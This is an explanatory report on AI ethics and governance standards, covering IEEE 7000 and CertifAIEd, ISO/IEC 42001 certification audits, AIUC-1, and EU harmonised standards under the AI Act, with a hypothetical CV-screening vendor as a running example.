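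| Privacy | Applicants' data serve one vacancy only | The vendor deletes CVs six months after the vacancy closes | The model supplier keeps copies | The contract forbids copies, and the vendor checks |

Anyone who later questions a feature can trace it back to the value it serves. Some requirements also apply to the organisation, since the second row works only if the employer has enough recruiters to do the reading. After the launch, the team returns to the register if the expected benefits do not appear or new harms emerge.

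Most of the evidence that the method helps comes from the people who designed it. Spiekermann and Winkler report that, across three case studies, it uncovered ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, told Spiekermann that the method would change 80–85% of how one designs a system, and that he would use it again. The telemedicine case was less encouraging, because the business purpose was already fixed and management was reluctant to change it. These studies count the concerns a team finds and the changes it makes to a design. They don't measure whether the finished products are better for people, which is harder to study.

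### Levels of transparency and records of bias

IEEE 7001, approved in 2021, distinguishes five groups that need different kinds of transparency: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each group, it defines levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5 in terms that an assessor can test.

For users, level 1 requires accessible information, with examples of how the system will behave. Level 2 adds interactive training material. At level 3, a recruiter could ask the CV-screening tool why it had just given an applicant a low score. At level 4, the recruiter could ask what the tool would do in a hypothetical case, such as the same CV with two more years of experience. Level 5 requires a continuous explanation that adapts to what the user needs to know.

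IEEE 7001 leaves it to the vendor, the buyer or a regulator to decide what level of transparency a product must reach, so a vendor could reach level 3 for recruiters while offering rejected applicants nothing. The scale is still useful because an employer can write "level 3 for users" into a contract and check whether the product meets it, which would not be possible with a general promise to be transparent.

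IEEE 7003, a standard on algorithmic bias, was still a draft in July 2024, and the final text is dated 2024. Under the standard, developers keep a "bias profile" throughout a system's life. The profile records whom the system affects, how well the data represent them, which biases the team looked for, what the team did about those biases and how it will watch for changes once the system is in use.

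The standard sets no maximum difference between groups. A single limit would be hard to defend, because a screening tool exists to treat applicants differently. It should reject applicants for a nursing job for lacking a nursing licence but not for having a foreign surname, and many cases are less clear. The developer therefore has to decide which differences are justified and record the reasons. The CertifAIEd criteria on bias are similar and, according to Hessami, cover the "justified use of protected characteristics", such as age or sex.

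### How CertifAIEd assesses a product

CertifAIEd assesses a finished product, service or system against its own criteria, not against the text of IEEE 7000. IEEE SA's *City of Vienna Earns IEEE AI Ethics Certification Mark* (2021) defines four sets of criteria. Transparency concerns openness about the choices behind a system's design and operation. Accountability means that people and organisations remain responsible for what the system does. The criteria on algorithmic bias aim to prevent systematic errors with unfair results, and those on privacy protect people's private life and identity. Each set is divided into factors that help meet its aim and factors that hinder it. Hessami's list for accountability, for instance, includes human oversight as a help and "rubber stamping" as a hindrance. An example of rubber stamping would be a recruiter who approves every shortlist without reading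 it.

IEEE SA's *AI Ethics Certification* describes four stages. First, an IEEE-authorised assessor agrees the scope with the company. Second, the two profile the values that the product affects and use this profile to choose which of the four sets of criteria apply. Third, the assessor supplies and explains the criteria, and the company gathers evidence that its product meets each one. The assessor comments on the evidence, and the company writes it all up in a "Case for Ethics". Finally, a separate certifier reviews this document, writes a report and decides whether to issue the certificate. Certified products go into a public registry.

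The assessor is thus partly a coach, and the certifier provides the independent check. But the certifier mainly examines documents that the company wrote, and the company helped to decide what they should cover. Shin, Kwak and colleagues (2023) compared CertifAIEd with three other schemes in *Trends of Artificial Intelligence Product Certification Programs* and found that most settled the scope and test items by agreement with the client. Some flexibility makes sense, because privacy criteria matter little for software that handles no personal data. But a CV-screening vendor could in principle earn an AI ethics mark for accountability alone, without anyone assessing its tool for bias.

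Shin and colleagues wanted an international standard to harmonise such schemes. IEEE has since worked with VDE, a German engineering association, and Positive AI, a French industry group, on a joint specification for assessing trustworthiness. An IEEE working group has adopted it as the basis for a standard, according to Silicon Canals' *IEEE Standards Association Announces Joint Specification V1.0*.

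IEEE's descriptions of the product certificate give no period of validity. IEEE SA's *From Compliance to Competitive Advantage* recommends "regular recertification" but gives no interval. By contrast, Shin and colleagues report that certificates under the World Economic Forum's framework for facial recognition last one year, and that the French testing laboratory LNE repeats its audit every year for three years. Without a fixed term, a buyer has to ask when the assessment took place and how much the software has changed since.

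### The Vienna email sorter

The first product to go through the process was an email-sorting system at Wiener Stadtwerke, a utility company owned by the city of Vienna. Its energy subsidiary receives more than 1,000 customer emails a day, and an employee used to spend the whole day sorting them into about 15 categories. The company trained a machine-learning model on several hundred thousand emails that staff had already sorted. The model now sorts the emails, and a person still reads and answers each one.

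Dietmar Schabus, a data scientist at Wiener Stadtwerke, described the assessment in IEEE SA's *The IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics*. The company first explained the system to a panel of five IEEE experts. For each of 26 values, including dignity, trust and the avoidance of discrimination, the panel estimated how likely the system was to undermine it. The panel judged the overall risk to be low and accountability to be the most relevant of the four sets of criteria. Because the risk was low, the company had to address only 43 of the accountability criteria. These included technical matters, such as error analysis, and organisational ones, such as whether people kept their authority over the system.

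The company responded with a 150-page document that included software details, screenshots, minutes of meetings and organisation charts. This was quite a bit of work, according to a slide in *KI in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* (Neppel, Schabus and colleagues, 2022). The panel commented on every criterion, suggested improvements and recommended certification.

The low-risk rating seems fair, since the software's typical mistake is to send an email to the wrong team. The publicity went beyond what the assessment covered. In November 2021 IEEE announced that Vienna was the first city in the world to earn the mark, although the certificate covered one piece of software at one municipal company. In the same announcement, the company's deputy director general, Peter Weinelt, presented the certification as a response to the need for data protection, but privacy was one of the three sets that the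 panel had not selected.

Schabus concluded that the framework is practical for companies and strict enough to protect the public. He can speak with authority on whether it is practical, but as an employee of the certified company he is not the best judge of whether it is strict enough. The email sorter was also an easy case, so it could not show how the process handles a product that deserves to fail.

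### Certified products and certified people

IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd Product Certification* links to the registry of certified products, but neither it nor IEEE's other accounts of the programme give a total. Apart from the email sorter, these sources and the trade press name two certified products. One is customs software from the Austrian start-up Digicust. Euro Security's *TÜV SÜD issues certificate for ethically responsible Artificial Intelligence applications to Digicust* (2024) reported that the testing company TÜV SÜD took about a year to certify it.

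The other is ThinQ ON, a smart-home hub from LG Electronics. IEEE SA's *LG AI Research's 2025 Ethical Priorities* calls it the first AI product to receive the certificate, a claim that seems to conflict with the two earlier certifications. LG AI Research, a sister organisation of LG Electronics, is an authorised assessor and supported the certification. IEEE SA stresses that it carried out its own review, and that review was the only part of the process independent of the LG group.

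There are far more certified people than known certified products. By November 2024, IEEE had authorised 167 assessors in 28 countries. It also offers a separate certificate for individuals, which lasts three years. According to IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd Professional Certification*, applicants need a year's experience of using AI at work and must take a course and pass an exam. A non-member who studies alone pays $1,448 in total. The public list of certificate holders has nearly 200 names.

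In 2026 IEEE added a cheaper option for products. A licensed assessor can carry out a basic review and let the company use the logo "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". IEEE SA's *What is the IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Licensing & Product Registry Program* states that such products do not meet the requirements for certification. The company pays $499 a year for a listing and can upgrade to full certification for $2,999. Small firms may welcome the cheaper first step, but few shoppers are likely to notice the difference between "assessed" and "certified". This confusion could matter more as IEEE moves into consumer goods. IEEE SA's *Responsible AI for Children* (2026) promotes certification for AI products that children use.

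### Can a standard settle questions of value?

IEEE 7000 leaves the choice of values open, and the argument for doing so is that the choice depends on the context. Spiekermann and Winkler compare how two voice assistants responded in 2017 to a user who said "I am so sad". Amazon's Alexa said it wished it had arms to give a cuddle, while the Russian company Yandex's assistant said that nobody had said life was fun. The first reply expresses compassion and the second toughness. Neither value is on the usual lists of AI principles, which more than 80 institutions have published.

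Spiekermann and Winkler add that a ready-made list of principles can narrow a team's view. Two groups of students in Vienna studied a system for tracking older customers inside a fashion shop. The group that had read such a list named privacy as the main ethical issue. The other group had no list but went to the shop and talked to customers, who cared most about getting help and minded the tracking less if they got it. This is weak evidence against lists, because the visit to the shop may explain the difference.

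A company can follow every step of the standard and still choose badly. In the telemedicine case, the analysis suggested prioritising either equal treatment for patients or the growth of doctors' knowledge, and the chief executive chose equality. Another executive might have had worse priorities. A CV-screening vendor could consult applicants, record that they want a human reader, then rank speed above this and set itself a lenient target. An auditor would then test the tool against that target. IEEE's *Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design* (2021) describes conforming projects as balancing time and budget against longer-term social values, but a company under commercial pressure may not balance them as an applicant would.

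The standard limits how companies can rank values by requiring a check against laws and guidelines. Spiekermann and Winkler expect this check to move privacy back up the shop's list, whatever the customers said. But it does not help where the law sets no rule, for example on how many good applicants a tool may miss. The Value Register is a better safeguard because executives who have approved a ranking cannot easily claim later that nobody warned them, provided that a court, regulator or customer gets to see the register.

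The method's philosophy makes the objection harder to answer. It draws on the early twentieth-century German philosopher Max Scheler, who held that values exist independently of anyone's opinion and have a natural order. Spiekermann and Winkler write that a chief executive may think privacy outdated but cannot change the fact that it is a value. If they are right, a company can rank values wrongly, and the mistake will not show up even in a complete register. Otherwise, the ranking records little more than the preferences of the people who took part.

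Another objection is that the working group's more than 30 experts were not elected and cannot be voted out, so it is fair to ask what entitles them to make value choices for everyone else. IEEE can answer that the standard is voluntary and leaves those choices to others, though the group itself chose the three ethical theories and gave company leaders a central role in the ranking. Spiekermann and Winkler acknowledge that all three theories come from Western philosophy. They reply that Confucian and Buddhist thought have close equivalents of the virtuous person, and that the fourth question makes room for other traditions.

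The objection is stronger against CertifAIEd, because IEEE itself chose the four themes a product can be certified on. Software that tracks warehouse workers second by second could be transparent, accountable, unbiased and careful with data, and the workers might still have good reason to reject it.

A standards committee needs less of a mandate on questions that legislators have already settled. Many countries forbid employers to mark down applicants for being women, so a vendor can use IEEE 7003 to check for this bias without anyone at IEEE deciding whether it is wrong. No such law settles whether every applicant deserves to have a person read their application, so the answer will depend on the vendor's ranking or the assessor's criteria.

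## Certifying how an organisation manages AI

An auditor working to ISO/IEC 42001 examines how an organisation manages AI, whereas CertifAIEd assesses a product. Any organisation that makes, sells or uses AI can apply for ISO/IEC 42001 certification, including a sole trader or a government department. The standard came out in December 2023 and has the same structure as ISO's other management standards, such as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. A company already certified to one of those can therefore reuse some of its procedures.

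### What the standard requires

The company starts by defining the scope of its management system. The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), requires it to put the scope in writing after considering its role, the law and the needs of people with an interest in its AI. The CV-screening vendor could include the whole company or only the team that builds the scoring model. The standard's other requirements apply only within that scope.

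Top management must then adopt an AI policy, provide the resources to carry it out, and make someone responsible for reporting on how well the system works.

The company then assesses risks, using its own criteria for telling acceptable ones from unacceptable ones. It estimates how likely each risk is and what the consequences would be for the organisation, for individuals and for society. The company therefore has to consider harm to applicants, so the complaint that "risk" in ISO/IEC 42001 means only risk to the organisation is partly wrong. But the standard directs the company to risks that affect its own AI objectives, and the company decides how much harm is acceptable. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) says the standard leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contract or law.

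In a separate impact assessment, the vendor must work out how its software could affect individuals, groups and society, both in its intended use and under foreseeable misuse. An employer might, for example, take a tool designed to rank applicants for sales jobs and use it to choose which existing staff to dismiss. The vendor must document the results and consider them in its risk assessment, but it decides who else may see them.

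Once the system is running, the company has to check it. CMS's *Managing AI*, a law firm's summary of the draft standard, describes regular monitoring, internal audits and management reviews. When the company finds a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement, it must correct the problem, look for the root cause and record what it did. If the vendor discovers that a release went out without a bias test, it can correct the problem by running the test, but it also needs to find out why nobody noticed and perhaps change its software to block untested releases.

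Davies writes in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* that the standard gives little detail. This is partly deliberate, because the same text has to work for a bank, a hospital and a start-up.

### Choosing the controls

A control is a measure that changes a risk, such as a test, a rule or a log. Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives, according to a guide by Mohandas for the network Women in CyberSecurity. The controls cover areas such as policy, data, impact assessment and supplier relations.

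The company first decides which controls its own risks call for, then compares them with Annex A to see whether it has missed anything. It may add controls of its own. It then writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the necessary controls and explains why each control was included or excluded. A company can leave out a control if its risk assessment shows no need for it and no law or contract requires it. For instance, an employer that only buys AI tools could reasonably exclude the controls on designing them.

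Part of the vendor's statement might look like this. The control names come from NIST's comparison of the final draft with its own risk framework, but the decisions are invented.

| Control | Decision | Vendor's reason | What an auditor might ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of data | Include | Past hiring decisions may contain bias | Who checked the latest training data, and what did they find? |
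| Recording of event logs | Include | Staff must be able to trace a disputed score | Can you show the log for this applicant? |
| Suppliers | Include | Another company provides the underlying model | How do you learn that the supplier has changed it? |
| External reporting | Exclude | Employers deal with complaints | How would you hear from an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejected? |
| Paired-CV test (vendor's own addition) | Include | Annex A names no particular bias test | What difference in scores counts as a failure? |

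An auditor could challenge the exclusion in the fourth row, which looks weak because an employer may never pass on a complaint. If the vendor had identified unfair rejections as a serious risk in its risk assessment, the exclusion would contradict its own findings. If the vendor had overlooked that risk, the auditor would have to notice the gap without any mention of it in the paperwork.

Management must approve the plan for dealing with the risks and formally accept those that remain.

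### The vendor's audit, step by step

Certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to the certification of every kind of management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a form that India's accreditation board uses to check certification bodies, sets out the clauses of both.

The vendor first applies, stating the scope it wants and whether a consultant helped build its management system. It must also say if it wants to withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certification body concludes that it cannot audit the system properly without this material, the audit must wait until the vendor grants access.

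Stage 1 is mainly a review of documents such as the policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability. The auditors judge whether the vendor is ready for stage 2. If they notice, for example, that the impact assessment never considers applicants with disabilities, they report this as a concern, and the vendor has time to deal with it before stage 2.

In stage 2 the auditors check whether the vendor does what its documents describe. They interview staff, watch people work and look at records, usually on site, although the rules allow remote auditing if the certification body has analysed the risks. At the closing meeting they must tell the client that they saw only a sample and that this makes their findings uncertain.

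An auditor who checks only a small sample can easily miss a problem. If the vendor made 200 releases in a year and skipped the bias test on 20 of them, an auditor who picks five releases at random has a 59% chance of finding no skipped tests. If the auditor picks 20 releases, the chance falls to about 11%.

When auditors find a nonconformity, they record which requirement the vendor failed to meet and the evidence for it. They may not suggest the cause or the solution, since they would then be judging their own advice at the next visit. A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its purpose. Repeatedly skipping bias tests would probably qualify. The vendor must fix a major nonconformity, and the certification body must verify the fix before issuing a certificate. If that takes more than six months from the end of stage 2, the auditors have to repeat stage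 2. For a minor nonconformity, such as one missing training record, the certification body only needs to accept the vendor's plan to fix it before issuing the certificate.

Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to certify the organisation. The certificate states its scope, its expiry date and the version of the statement of applicability it is based on.

A certificate normally lasts three years. The certification body does a surveillance audit in each of the first two years, the first within twelve months of the decision to certify. In the third year, before the certificate expires, it audits the whole system again. The Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework* describes the surveillance audits as abbreviated reviews that concentrate on how the system operates and test a sample of the controls. The certification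 body must suspend the certificate if the vendor seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or refuses an audit. If the vendor does not fix the problem in time, the certification body withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope.

Between visits, the vendor must report changes that could affect its management system, such as a new owner or a major change of process. The rules' examples don't include retraining the scoring model, so a vendor that retrains every week could deploy about fifty new versions between visits without reporting any of them.

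In 2026, Dynascale, a company close to the example, obtained ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates after a combined audit, according to Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026). Dynascale sells AI and workforce-management software and owns a company called Dynamic HR. The auditors, from the British Assessment Bureau, raised no nonconformities. That could reflect good preparation or a lenient audit, and customers cannot easily tell which, because audit reports are confidential unless the client releases them. An employer can ask the certification body to confirm a certificate's status and scope, but it would learn more by asking the vendor for the statement of applicability.

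### Who checks the certifier

ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements meant to ensure that auditors know something about AI. An auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent and four years' work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems. The auditor also needs at least 24 hours of training in auditing AI management systems and, within the past five years, must have spent ten days auditing management systems or taken part in three full audits. These requirements are modest for someone who may have to judge whether a vendor's bias tests make sense, but each member of the audit team doesn't need all the technical knowledge, and the team can bring in experts.

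Under the standard, audit team leaders should normally have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Because experienced people are scarce in a new field, three information-security audits are enough until the end of 2027, two years after the year of publication.

The rules on independence are stricter. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection" or "assessment". It can teach a public course on AI management, but not one for a single client. An auditor who has worked as a consultant for the vendor usually has to wait two years before taking part in the vendor's audit. The vendor still chooses and pays the certification body, a conflict of interest common to many kinds of audit.

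Accreditation bodies enforce these rules. On NABCB's form, the certification body lists the procedure that meets each clause, and the board's assessors mark whether it complies. Accreditors also send staff to watch auditors at work. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredits certification bodies in the United States, and its *ISO/IEC 42001* lists ISO/IEC 42006 among the documents that applicants must follow. The British and Dutch counterparts are UKAS and the Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA). In March 2026 BSI (2026), which sells certification against ISO/IEC 42001 and also has a vote on the standard, announced that it was the first certification body accredited for it by all three.

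Firms without accreditation can also sell certificates, and buyers may not notice the difference. The Cloud Security Alliance traces some of the confusion to an organisation that claimed to hold the first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before the standard's final draft was released.

### How many certificates there are

ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are still rare. NovelVista, a training company, cites industry compilations that put the number at about 350 worldwide by mid-2026. AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001*, an unsigned reference page, reports more than 100 in the first eighteen months after the standard's publication. Neither figure is official, and such lists can miss companies that do not publicise their certificates. For comparison, GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) shows about 1.47 million certificates for ISO 9001 and 97,000 for ISO/IEC 27001, and does not list ISO/IEC 42001 among its sixteen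 standards.

Interest in the standard is much wider. In research that BSI published, 26% of organisations said they were taking steps to align with it. But a company can say this without showing anything to an auditor, so the figure is weak evidence of how many will apply for certification.

Several large AI developers hold certificates. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced one in November 2024 for four named services, including Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from various developers. AWS passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. The AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* names Anthropic, which obtained its certificate in January 2025, and IBM, for its Granite models. It calls Anthropic's certificate the first, but AWS's came two months earlier. AI Era adds Microsoft, whose certificate covers its 365 Copilot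 assistant.

A certificate applies only to the services named in its scope, so a developer that certifies how it manages one product has shown nothing about how it manages its others.

### What a certificate leaves open

Even for a product within its scope, the certificate does not certify that the system is "safe, lawful or fair" (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). The certification rules require each certificate to state that it does not authorise product labelling, and they forbid holders from implying that the certification body has approved what they sell.

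Marketing can obscure what certification covers. BSI says in its announcement that its accreditation helps organisations demonstrate that their AI systems are "developed, deployed, and managed ethically". An employer could easily take that to mean that an auditor had tested the CV-screening software for fairness.

The audit is indirectly linked to the product, because auditors must determine whether the vendor has achieved the objectives it set for its management system. They can ask for the results if the vendor has promised to keep the average difference between men's and women's scores below 2 points, but they have much less to check if it has promised only to "promote fairness". Two vendors with identical certificates may therefore have committed themselves to very different things.

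An assessor judging an individual system needs criteria for the system itself. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts ISO/IEC 42001 with a catalogue from Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, that assessors can follow step by step to examine a system's technical properties.

The certificate also does not show that a company complies with the EU AI Act. CEN approved ISO/IEC's text unchanged as a European standard in March 2026, but it is not a harmonised standard under the Act.

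### Does certification change what companies do?

Older management standards offer the best evidence on this question, since accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001 began only in 2024 and, as *LAAF* (2026) notes, there is still little evidence on adoption. Researchers have to separate selection (good companies may be more likely to apply) from treatment (applying may make companies better). Either effect helps an employer choosing between vendors, because the certified vendor is likely to be better, but only treatment matters for a government deciding whether to make certification compulsory.

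The clearest results concern OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work that ISO 45001 has since replaced. In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (2024), Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel combined records from large certification companies with American government data on injuries from 1995 to 2016. They found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than others, and that certification then reduced the number of cases by about 20%.

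ISO 14001, the environmental standard, has a more mixed record. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities subject to air-pollution law. They found that certified facilities spent less time in breach of the rules, even after controlling for the possibility that better-run plants were more likely to join. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, Aravind and Christmann (2011) found that certified facilities that had implemented the standard thoroughly performed better environmentally than those that had done so superficially. Both groups had passed their audits, so outsiders could not tell them apart by the certificate alone.

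*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. Adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, jobs and pay. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not. ISO 9001 is about quality for customers, and its benefits did not carry over strongly to worker safety. Matching cannot rule out that companies sought certification because they already expected to grow.

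These findings give some reason to expect that ISO/IEC 42001 will improve conduct, at least in companies that take it seriously. But harm from AI can be harder to count than workplace injuries. A factory can count its injuries, and American law requires many employers to record them, so managers can see whether their safety system works. A CV-screening vendor has no similar count of the good applicants its software wrongly rejected, so it could follow every procedure without knowing whether it had reduced that harm.

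### AIUC-1 and more frequent testing

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It tries to address two weaknesses of management-system certificates, the lack of product tests and the long gaps between audits. The company behind it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), also offers insurance against losses that agents cause. The CV-screening vendor might consider AIUC-1 if its software began to email applicants and arrange interviews by itself.

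In autumn 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, announced that they would pair AIUC-1 with SOC 2 examinations. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm reports on a service company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. Many business customers already ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that the combination adds quarterly technical testing of agents to established audit practice.

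| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How an organisation manages AI | A service company's controls | An AI agent and the safeguards around it |
| Who wrote the criteria | National bodies through ISO and IEC | AICPA | AIUC |
| Does the assessor have to test the AI? | No | No | Yes |
| How often | Every year, with a full audit every three years | Usually every year | Technical tests every quarter |
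| Result | Certificate | Auditor's report and opinion | Certificate |

If a fault is equally likely to appear at any time, a yearly check that can detect it will find it after six months on average, and a quarterly check after six weeks. Even with quarterly checks, a vendor that updates its agent every week would release about thirteen versions for each round of tests.

The insurance could make AIUC more careful, because whoever insures a bad agent stands to pay for the damage. But AIUC also wrote the standard, gains when more companies adopt it, and can change the text without the agreement of national bodies. Desai calls the pairing promising but adds that credible results depend on the assessor's expertise and independence as well as on good methods. Desai is chief executive of Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments, and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Evidence on whether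 certified agents cause less harm would carry more weight, but AIUC-1 is too new for much of it to exist.

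## European standards that carry legal weight

A company that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act once the European Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. Authorities must then treat the company's product as lawful on the points the standard covers unless they can show that it is not. An AIUC-1 or ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may win a vendor customers, but it does not change the vendor's position under the Act.

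### What the law leaves to the standards

The EU has divided the work this way since 1985, when it adopted its "New Approach" to product law. Legislators write "essential requirements" for what a product must achieve, and standards bodies supply the technical detail.

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act contain the essential requirements for high-risk systems, which include recruitment software. Training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, people must be able to oversee the system effectively, and the system must be appropriately accurate. The articles do not specify which groups of applicants a CV-screening vendor's data should represent, or how many good candidates its software may miss. Legislators had some reason to be vague, because the articles also apply to software that marks exams or assesses asylum claims, and amending an EU regulation is slow.

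Developers of general-purpose models have a code of practice instead of harmonised standards. According to the European Commission, both are voluntary aids to compliance, but only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity.

### From request to citation

The Commission starts the process with a standardisation request, which specifies the parts of a law the standards bodies should cover. It sent CEN and CENELEC a request on AI in May 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it with a revised one in 2025. The request covers ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

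CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, JTC 21, then writes the drafts. Seven Commission officials follow its work as observers. They explain the law and point out where a draft departs from it, but they do not vote or write the text. The two organisations must also report to the Commission every six months, including on how they have helped small businesses and civil society take part.

A finished draft goes to public enquiry. National standards bodies collect comments, which anyone may submit, and say whether they approve the draft. JTC 21 normally revises the text in response and sends it back to the national bodies for a formal vote. If the draft passes, CEN and CENELEC publish it as a European standard, but it has no special legal effect yet.

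The Commission next assesses whether the standard does what the law requires. It often hires consultants for this, but for AI it chose to rely on its own staff. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts as a rehearsal. The Commission told the Ombudsman that, under the officials' checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, have reproducible tests, and set requirements for the product rather than for the company's competence or resources. A toy standard can meet these criteria by stating how hard a tester must pull on a teddy bear's eye. Nobody has agreed on a comparable test for whether a CV score is fair, and the officials found problems with the level of detail in the drafts' technical requirements, as well as with the drafts' scope and how the standards fitted together.

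If the assessment is favourable, the Commission adopts a decision that cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. An annex to the standard shows which clause corresponds to which legal requirement. Member states and the European Parliament can object afterwards, and the Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

### The first AI standard to complete the process

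EN 18286, on quality management, was the first of JTC 21's standards to complete all these stages. Its public enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and announced its publication at the end of that month in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

The standard now has legal effect. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, records that the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 and that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation five days later. Some older sources still describe the standard as uncited. For example, the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which dates from June, lists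 it as "Not Harmonized".

EN 18286 sets out the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires from providers, the companies that put high-risk systems on the market or into service under their own name. In the enquiry draft, "quality" means compliance with all the requirements of the Act that apply to providers, so a vendor with satisfied customers would still have poor quality if its software violated the Act.

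To follow the draft, the CV-screening vendor would first identify the legal requirements that apply to its software and write a strategy for meeting them. It would make named people responsible for the work and ensure they had the necessary skills. Other clauses cover design, testing, data management, suppliers and changes to the system. After the sale, the vendor would have to monitor the software's performance and report serious incidents. The draft's definition of a complaint includes any statement that a system has caused harm, whoever makes it, so a letter from a rejected applicant saying the software had harmed them would count.

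The draft is less firm on consulting the people affected, because its procedures for consultation on fundamental rights are in an "informative" annex, which offers guidance but sets no requirements. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, nevertheless welcomed the result in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) because it turns legal requirements into verifiable processes. ANEC's experts had worked on the text from the beginning, so they know it well but are partly judging their own work.

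### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

The Commission prefers to use international standards where it can, and many companies wanted to use the ISO/IEC 42001 certificates they already had. But when the Commission assessed that standard against Article 17, it found that the two differ fundamentally in the meaning of "risk" and in the purpose of their management systems.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation decides for itself how much risk to accept and which controls it needs. Article 17 of the EU AI Act is meant to ensure that a provider complies with the Act, and the provider cannot drop any of the elements the article lists. For example, a CV-screening vendor has to monitor its software after the sale and report serious incidents, whatever its own risk assessment concludes.

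The structure of EN 18286 reflects the difference. The enquiry draft has one clause on risks to the functioning of the management system, such as the departure of the only employee who understands the bias tests. A separate clause on risks appears in the chapter on product development, and the introduction states that the requirements explicitly address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

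Work done for ISO/IEC 42001 is still useful. An annex matches the clauses of the two standards, and companies can build the draft's requirements into a management system they already have.

### What the presumption does in a dispute

Suppose a national authority suspects that the CV-screening software marks down applicants over 50. If the vendor has not followed a harmonised standard, it has to convince the authority that its own way of choosing and checking data satisfies the Act. They could argue for months about what "sufficiently representative" means.

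Suppose the Commission has cited a standard on datasets and the vendor has followed it. According to the Commission, the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. An authority could show that the vendor skipped a step, and the presumption would no longer apply. It could also show that the software breaks the law even though the vendor followed every step, but that is harder because the authority would have to argue that the standard itself was inadequate for this product. The Act also lets authorities demand changes to a system that complies with the law but still presents a risk.

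A vendor gains the presumption of conformity by following the standard, so it does not need a certificate, though one may help to prove that it followed the standard. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. A vendor that follows EN 18286 today gains the presumption only for its quality management system, and would still have to prove by other means that its data are representative and its software is accurate.

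The presumption carries less weight in disputes between private parties, as the Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016). An Irish builder had bought crushed stone for a youth centre in Dublin under a contract that required it to meet the Irish version of a harmonised standard. Minerals in the stone made it swell, and the building's floors and ceilings cracked. The Court ruled that the presumption did not bind the Irish courts in deciding whether the stone was of merchantable quality under the contract. The case concerned an older law on construction products, but a similar argument could apply to AI. If an employer sued the CV-screening vendor for selling it a useless product, the vendor could probably not win just by showing that the product met a harmonised standard.

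### The delays

CEN and CENELEC had finished none of the standards by the original deadline of the end of April 2025. The original timetable allowed less than two years for the whole set, on subjects where engineers had few settled methods to write down. EN 18286 alone took about three years and five months from the first request to citation. The decision not to accept ISO/IEC 42001 probably added to the work, since JTC 21 had to write its own text on quality management.

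In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures intended to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small drafting group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then comment on them before the public enquiry.

Skipping the formal vote after a successful enquiry, which the measures also allowed, means that comments from the enquiry have to wait for the next version of the standard, which JTC 21 is to begin preparing as soon as the first comes out. Suppose a consumer group points out that a draft lets vendors choose which groups of applicants to include in their bias tests. If enough national bodies have approved the draft anyway, the first edition will appear with the gap still in it. The Commission could refuse to cite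 that edition, but skipping the vote would then have saved little time.

EN 18286 seems to have gone through the longer procedure, since iTeh Standards records that a formal vote closed in June 2026. The other drafts were well behind it.

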